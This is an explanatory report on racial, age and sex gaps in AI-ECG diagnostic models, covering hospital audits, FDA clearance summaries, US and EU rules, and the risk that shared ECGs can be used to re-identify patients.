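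Black patients had the highest C-index with every model, so their C-index must have fallen the most after the switch to the pretrained one. The gap between the highest and lowest group C-index was 0.050 with the ordinary network and 0.028 with the pretrained model. The pretrained model was worse for every group, so its lowest C-index must be below the ordinary network's lowest. If the published gaps compare each group's average C-index, the C-index for Black patients must therefore have fallen by more than 0.022, while the overall C-index fell by only 0.009. The pretrained model would put at least 22 more of every 1,000 comparable pairs of Black patients in the wrong order.

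Philosophers call this levelling down, meaning that equality increases because some people become worse off and nobody becomes better off. On this evidence, a hospital has little reason to prefer the pretrained model. The model could still have an advantage in calibration or in missed cases at a given threshold, which the C-index does not measure, but Patel and colleagues reported neither. They also did not test whether the differences between the racial gaps were statistically significant.

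The Stanford experiment with demographic inputs is a less clear case. Predictions seem to have become somewhat more accurate for young Black patients and somewhat less accurate for the other groups, though the gain was not significant. If larger studies confirmed the gain, a hospital could avoid this trade-off by using the new network for the patients it helped and the original for everyone else, although it would again be choosing a method by race.

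### Why Black patients had the highest C-index

Patel and colleagues' finding that rankings were best in Black patients is compatible with Kaur and colleagues' finding that they were poor in young Black patients. Across all ages, the Stanford network also had a slightly higher AUC for Black patients (0.78) than for white patients (0.77). Patel and colleagues did not divide their results by age, so their average could have masked a weakness limited to people under 40.

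Their patients were also different. Everyone had high blood pressure or a previous heart attack, which probably excluded most young adults. A healthy 30-year-old Black woman with inverted T waves could be in the Stanford data but not in theirs. A network's mistakes about healthy young people would therefore have little effect on the C-index.

Patel and colleagues suggest that the higher frequency of heart failure in Black patients gave the models more useful pairs for training. This is doubtful, because there were so many more white patients that they still accounted for about five times as many cases. The Black patients may instead have varied more in age or severity of illness, which would make them easier to rank. Comparing Black and white patients matched for age, blood pressure and previous heart attacks would test this explanation.

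### Pretraining and small groups

Patel and colleagues take their results as a sign that pretraining reduces racial gaps, since the version of ECG-FM without it had the largest gap. However, they also froze the pretrained version's weights, while they trained the other version from scratch. They acknowledge that either the pretraining or the freezing could explain the result. Training all the weights of both versions on the same labelled ECGs would isolate the effect of pretraining.

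There is good reason to think pretraining could help groups with few recorded cases. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* compared DeepECG-SSL, which was pretrained on 1.9 million ECGs without using their labels, with DeepECG-SL, which learned only from labelled ECGs. The two did equally well with at least 10% of the labelled training data, but with only 1%, the pretrained model's AUC was 0.09 higher. Having few cases from a group is somewhat like having little labelled data, but a random 1% of patients resembles the other 99%, while the signs of disease in a small demographic group may differ from those in everyone else.

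The DeepECG fairness test does not show whether this helps in practice. It compared sensitivity and false-positive rates between men and women and between three age groups (under 55, 55 to 75 and over 75), but not between racial groups. The rates were only marginally more even across the groups tested for DeepECG-SSL than for DeepECG-SL.

The test also combined all 77 ECG findings into one figure for each group, so similar results on common findings could hide large gaps in rare ones. In a hypothetical example, a model detects a normal rhythm in 99% of 10,000 men and 99% of 10,000 women, but detects a rare disease in 80 of 100 men and only 40 of 100 women. Its combined sensitivity is 98.8% for men and 98.4% for women, although it misses three times as many women as men with the disease.

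Hsieh and colleagues compared racial groups, and their pretrained model detected low ejection fraction about equally well in all of them, even when they adapted it using data from white patients only. But they had no version without pretraining to compare it with, so pretraining may not have been the reason. The Mayo network, which was not pretrained, also performed about equally well across groups.

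None of these studies of pretrained models reports results for young Black women, the group in which the Stanford gap was largest. A useful test would measure how well a pretrained model ranks these women by risk, how many cases it misses among them at a fixed threshold, and how accurate its predicted risks are.

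## Clinical use: testing, regulation and privacy

A hospital that wants to use an AI-ECG model cannot rely on published accuracy alone. The Mayo model for detecting low ejection fraction missed about 14% of cases in Minnesota and 73% in Russia, and few studies report errors at a fixed threshold for combined age, sex and race groups. The hospital therefore needs to test the model on its own patients. Testing it on smaller groups takes more data than most hospitals have, and the public documents on approved products provide only some of the missing information.

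### What to measure

Before adopting a model, a hospital can run it on stored ECGs from patients who also had a reliable test for the disease, such as an echocardiogram. It should use the threshold its doctors will use, and count the missed cases and false alarms in each group. It should also count the ECGs the software rejects, since at one New York hospital a machine setting left about a third of patients without a result.

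Calibration needs to be checked separately in each group, but some products make this impossible. Tempus ECG-Low EF, Tempus AI's product for detecting low ejection fraction, calculates an "uncalibrated risk score" and shows the doctor only whether it is above the threshold, according to Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF* (2025). The hospital can still measure what share of positive results are correct in each group, but that share also depends on how common the condition is in that group.

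Measuring missed cases becomes harder once doctors act on a network's results, because they order more echocardiograms for flagged patients. In the EAGLE trial, 49.6% of flagged patients in the alert group had an echocardiogram, compared with about 17% of the others. Suppose a network flags 85 of 100 people with a low ejection fraction, and doctors scan flagged and unflagged people at those rates whether or not they have the condition. The scans would find 42 of the 85 flagged cases but fewer than 3 of the 15 missed ones, so the network would seem to catch 94% of cases instead of 85%.

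If doctors also scan unflagged patients more readily in one racial group than in another, the records could show a gap that does not exist or hide a real one. Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients from each group would solve this, but it is expensive. In the main American test of Anumana's low ejection fraction product, about 1.6% of unflagged patients had the disease. At that rate, 1,000 scans would find only about 16 missed cases.

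The hospital should also record what doctors do after an alert. If they scanned half of the flagged white patients but a third of the flagged Black patients, a model that was equally accurate for both groups would still lead to fewer diagnoses in Black patients.

### How many patients an audit needs

The number of people with the disease limits how precisely a hospital can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity *p* and a margin of error *d*, the number needed is approximately:

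*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *d*²

To estimate a sensitivity of 85% with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5 percentage points, a hospital needs 1.96² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05², or 196, people with the disease in each group. If 5% of patients have the disease, the hospital needs about 3,900 patients from each group.

| Margin of error | People with the disease, per group | Patients per group at 5% prevalence |
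|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 49 | 980 |
| ±5 points | 196 | 3,920 |
| ±3 points | 545 | 10,900 |

False alarms are much easier to measure. The same 3,920 patients include 3,724 without the disease, enough to estimate a specificity of 84% to within about 1.2 points.

Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring each one. With 196 cases in each, the margin of error for the difference in sensitivity is about 7 points, so an audit could easily miss a real gap of 5 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 85% and 80%, the hospital would need about 900 cases per group, or 18,000 patients per group at 5% prevalence.

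Combinations of age, sex and race are even harder to audit. If Black women under 40 make up 2% of the patients who get ECGs, a hospital would need about 196,000 patients to include 3,920 of them. It would probably need far more, because a low ejection fraction is less common at that age. Yet the Stanford heart failure network had its largest racial gap among women of this age, so an audit that leaves out the combination could miss such a gap.

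Hospitals that use the same model at the same threshold could pool their results. A single hospital could also measure sensitivity in each group by searching its echocardiogram archive for known cases, which avoids including thousands of healthy patients. But people who are already diagnosed may have more severe disease, and the model may detect them more easily. For groups that remain small, the hospital should publish the counts and the margin of error, because a finding of "no significant difference" could mean that it had too few patients.

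### What the public summaries of cleared products include

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary, written by the manufacturer, for most medical devices it clears for sale. Four summaries for AI-ECG products differ greatly in what they report about subgroups.

| Product | Cleared | Results by race | Results by age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anumana, low ejection fraction | September 2023 | No figures | No figures, though the summary describes how errors vary with age |
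| Tempus, low ejection fraction | July 2025 | No figures | No figures |
| Anumana, cardiac amyloidosis | April 2026 | Sensitivity and specificity for the best and worst groups only | The same for age; no figures for sex |
| Tempus, pulmonary hypertension | August 2026 | Counts and margins of error for every group | Counts and margins of error for every group |

None of them reports results for combinations such as older Black women.

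The FDA (2023) summary for Anumana's low ejection fraction product describes differences by race and sex only as "Not statistically significant". It is based on the four-hospital study by Carter and colleagues, which compared odds ratios, a test that could fail to detect differences between groups in the share of cases the product misses. If low ejection fraction was as common among the study's 1,371 Black patients as among its patients overall, about 108 of them had it. Even if the summary reported sensitivity for Black patients, the margin of error with so few cases would be nearly 7 percentage points.

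Anumana's amyloidosis product was less accurate for Black patients. The FDA (2026) summary gives a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 88.0% for Black patients, against 80.6% and 91.6% for white patients. At those rates, the product would wrongly flag about 120 of every 1,000 Black patients without the disease and 84 of every 1,000 white patients without it.

The type of amyloidosis may explain part of the difference in sensitivity. The product detected only 69.4% of cases of a hereditary form, which in the United States occurs mostly in people of African descent. But this cannot explain the extra false alarms, which occurred in patients without the disease. The summary gives no figures for Hispanic patients, so it cannot show whether the very low AUC in the earlier Mayo study, based on eight Hispanic patients with the disease, was due to chance.

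The FDA cleared the product because its overall results met preset targets of at least 75% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Results for Black patients also exceeded both targets, but sensitivity was only 66.2% in people with a body mass index of 35 or more, so a cleared product may not have met its targets in every group.

The summary for Tempus's pulmonary hypertension product, which looks for high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, is much more useful. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-PH* (2026) reproduces its full table. The product detected 109 of 121 cases in Black patients (90.1%) and 418 of 478 in white patients (87.4%), although 96% of the training ECGs came from white patients. In Asian patients, it detected 10 of 12 cases (83.3%), with a confidence interval from 51.6% to 97.9%. Readers could not tell from the percentage alone that this estimate of sensitivity is almost uninformative.

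Both Tempus products are for patients aged 40 or over. The age limit avoids errors in younger patients but leaves them without the tests. Anumana's low ejection fraction product covers all adults, though its sensitivity is lower in younger patients, according to its summary.

A hospital may also need to repeat its audit after software updates. The FDA can approve a plan that lets a manufacturer update a product without applying again. The FDA (2025) summary for Anumana's low ejection fraction product includes a requirement that overall sensitivity and specificity do not fall, but none for individual groups. Suppose 10% of cases are in Black patients, and an update lowers sensitivity from 85% to 80% for them but raises it from 85% to 87% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity would rise to 86.3%, so the update could meet the published criterion for sensitivity.

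In 2017 the FDA recommended that manufacturers analyse and report device results by age, race and ethnicity. Its draft guidance of January 2025 recommended subgroup results specifically for AI devices. Neither document is binding, which may be why the summaries vary so much. The detailed Tempus table shows that a manufacturer can publish these results without much difficulty.

### The American rule on discrimination

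Hospitals have their own duties under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that the term covers software and paper flowcharts, so it includes AI-ECG models.

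Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the parts of the rule that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity, but the other provisions were still in force in June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* points to changed government priorities, a reorganised health department and the removal of online compliance resources.

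The duty to identify tools is poorly suited to AI-ECG models. Tempus's products take age and sex as inputs, so a hospital would have to list them. Anumana's low ejection fraction product takes only the ECG, but the ECG can also reveal age and sex, which a hospital could overlook if it checked only the inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to both companies' products, so measuring errors in each group is a better safeguard than checking inputs. Hospitals will struggle to do this when the manufacturer publishes no figures.

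### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act places stricter duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI-ECG software that an outside body must assess as a medical device, according to *Physicians’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in electrocardiography in clinical practice* (Allgårdh, Helgesson and Kihlbom, 2026). Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and to look for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination.

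These duties do not yet apply to AI-ECG products, because a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Council of the EU adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to Heuking (2026). The new date for AI built into regulated products, which should include medical devices, is 2 August 2028 (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). Some requirements may never apply in full, because the agreement allows the EU to limit them where medical device law already has equivalent rules (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

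Representative training data is a reasonable requirement but an unreliable sign of fairness. The Mayo network for low ejection fraction was trained mostly on white patients, yet it ranked patients within other racial groups about as well as it ranked white patients. Regulators would learn more from error rates in each group.

Calculating those rates requires knowing each patient's race. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats race and health as special categories of data, with strict limits on their use. The Omnibus added Article 4a to the AI Act, which allows developers of high-risk systems to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the main conditions: synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the purpose, and the developer must secure the special-category data, limit its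 reuse and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The old rule covered only developers of high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the new one also covers some organisations that use AI. These probably include a hospital auditing an AI-ECG model.

Even with permission to use race data, a hospital may never have recorded it. In principle, a network could estimate patients' race from their ECGs for the audit. But suppose a diagnostic model catches 90% of cases in one group and 80% in another of equal size. If the race network is right 78% of the time and its errors are random, the audit would show 87.8% and 82.2%, a gap of 5.6 points instead of 10. Estimating race would also create sensitive data about people who never provided it.

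### Race-specific thresholds in practice

Using separate thresholds at Stanford identified more of the missed heart failure cases among young Black women, but a hospital would have trouble doing this with current products. The Anumana and Tempus products give only a positive or negative result, so the hospital has no score to apply its own threshold to. The manufacturer would have to build the thresholds into the product and might need a new FDA clearance.

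In the United States, a race-specific threshold would also make race an input under Section 1557. A hospital could argue that the threshold reduces discrimination by making rates of missed diagnosis more equal across races. A patient refused a scan could reply that someone of another race with the same score would have received one. The rule requires reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination, but its text does not settle which argument should win.

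In Europe, the hospital would need a legal basis beyond Article 4a to use a race-specific threshold. The article allows temporary use of race data to correct a model, but applying the threshold requires knowing the race of every future patient. Thresholds by age or sex raise fewer problems in Europe because neither is a special category of data. American law covers both age and sex, but the FDA has cleared products that use them as inputs.

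### Race or social deprivation as an input

The main argument for using race is that leaving it out can make risk estimates wrong. The Stanford network underestimated heart failure risk in Black women, and a correction based on race could bring its estimates for them closer to the observed rates. Doctors might then offer follow-up to women they would otherwise have sent home.

One argument against correcting for race is that it is "a proxy without a mechanism", as Sartor and colleagues put it, because researchers have rarely separated the factors it stands for. A correction based on the average for Black Americans could be wrong for a recent Nigerian immigrant or a patient with one Black parent. It could also encourage doctors to treat a difference in living conditions as biological. A hospital can leave race out of a model's predictions and still use it to audit the model, since otherwise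 nobody would notice a gap in performance between racial groups.

In the Mass General Brigham interview, Armoundas favours replacing race in risk calculations with a social deprivation index, in line with revised American Heart Association policy. Such an index scores the area where a patient lives on measures like poverty, education and housing. Its advantages are that it would also raise the estimated risk of white patients in poor areas, and that it measures conditions governments can change.

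Whether a deprivation index would correct the errors depends on their cause. Suppose Black and white patients with a certain ECG have true risks of 20% and 15%, wherever they live, and the two groups are the same size. A model that ignores race would predict 17.5% for everyone. Now suppose 60% of the Black patients and 20% of the white patients live in deprived areas. A model that used deprivation would predict 18.8% in those areas and 16.7% elsewhere, so the average prediction would be 17.9% for Black patients and 17.1% for white patients. Most of the error would remain. If deprivation itself caused the difference in risk, the index could remove the error entirely.

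Researchers could test this by adding the index to a model and checking whether the model's predicted risks match the outcomes in each racial group. The income results from Massachusetts are not enough to decide this, because that study did not measure diagnostic errors. Body size is another alternative, and doctors can measure it directly.

Armoundas warns that a model could detect race in the electrocardiogram and use it in a way that leads to different health outcomes for different racial groups. This could happen whichever inputs a developer chooses, so the choice of inputs cannot replace an audit.

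### What a de-identified ECG reveals

An audit that combines ECGs with race, age and diagnosis also creates a privacy risk. Researchers usually share ECGs after removing names and other direct identifiers. *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* explains that American practice does not treat an ECG as protected health information, and that several collections are freely available online. Yet a neural network can estimate the patient's age, sex and possibly race from the recording, and may detect diseases the patient does not know they have.

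An ECG can also reveal who the patient is, if someone has another ECG with that patient's name on it. Macierzanka, Sau and colleagues (2025), in *Siamese neural network-enhanced electrocardiography can re-identify anonymized healthcare data*, measured this risk with 864,283 ECGs from 72,455 Boston patients. Their network converts each ECG into 128 numbers. It was trained to produce similar numbers for two ECGs from the same person and different numbers for ECGs from different people. To identify someone, it compares a named ECG with every ECG in a dataset and picks the closest match.

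| ECGs in the dataset | Correct match from the ECG alone | Correct match when sex and age decade are known |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 78.4% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 60.6% |
| 20,000 | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Picking at random from 20,000 ECGs would succeed 0.005% of the time. People with normal ECGs were easier to identify, with a success rate of 72.5% among 1,000 ECGs. The network's confidence was high in 28.9% of the searches among 1,000 ECGs, and at least 97% of those matches were correct.

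Newer networks can identify patients in larger collections. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, trained one on ECGs from Trieste, Italy, and tested it on two American collections. The closest match was correct for 82.9% of ECGs in a collection of 63,895 patients and 68.8% in one of 118,756. These figures are not directly comparable with those from Boston, because many patients had several other ECGs that could provide a match. In a smaller test with about 14,500 patients from the first collection, the success rate fell from 78.5% when the two recordings were a year apart to 64.3% when they were five years apart. An old ECG is therefore harder to match, but it can often still be linked to the patient.

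All these tests assume that the person is in the dataset. A real intruder often would not know whether this was true, and could mistake a stranger for the target. *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing* (Rahmani, 2025) also tested people who were absent from the data. The method wrongly matched 15.6% of them and failed to recognise 12.8% of those who were present. If an intruder searched for 1,000 people, of whom 10 were in the dataset, these rates would give about 9 true matches and 154 false ones. The study had only 109 participants, so the rates are uncertain, but they suggest that searching for one person known to be in a dataset is a more serious threat than searching for many people at random.

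The intruder must also have an ECG labelled with the person's name. Hospital staff, insurers and companies that sell ECG devices may have one, but most strangers would not. A successful match could expose everything else in the shared record, such as diagnoses and drugs.

Deleting age and sex from shared data would make matching harder, as the table shows, but it would prevent outside researchers from checking whether a model makes more errors for some groups. Controlled access seems a better compromise. Researchers would apply to use the data, agree not to identify anyone, and work on a secure system that the ECGs can't leave. Rahmani also recommends encrypted computation and differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person, but too much noise could hide errors in small groups.

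### What doctors expect from these models

Allgårdh and colleagues interviewed 12 doctors in Stockholm about AI-ECG in early 2024. All of them read ECGs daily or almost daily, but none had used an AI-ECG model in their work, so their answers are expectations based partly on older ECG software. Earlier participants referred eight of the 12, which may have made the group's views more alike.

Several doctors raised issues that an audit would address. They worried about biased algorithms and wanted models to be thoroughly validated and continually monitored in different populations. One suggested adding more patients from under-represented groups to the training data. Another was concerned about the security of medical records but did not want to leave out data if doing so made the model worse.

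The doctors agreed that AI-ECG should support physicians rather than replace them, and some wanted the physician to keep final responsibility. One compared the output to a laboratory result, which a doctor must check and sign, and said the doctor who signs should be responsible for a wrong diagnosis. Another thought developers should be responsible for making sure the model works.

A doctor's approval of each result offers little protection against unequal errors. The doctor may be unable to see the signs the network used, and one patient's result cannot reveal a difference between groups. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients with a low ejection fraction from each of two groups in a year, and the model misses 15% of cases in one group and 25% in the other. The model would then miss 3 cases in one group and 5 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the hospital or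 the manufacturer has enough data to detect the unequal error rates.

Interviewees also raised a privacy issue in ordinary care. An ECG taken for chest pain could reveal a risk of an unrelated disease that the patient never asked about. One doctor imagined telling a 22-year-old that an ECG showed an increased risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disorder, and wondered how that person should live with the news. Another thought it would be unethical to withhold a finding if treatment could prevent or delay the illness. Allgårdh and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance which findings to disclose, who will explain them and whether patients can decline to hear them.
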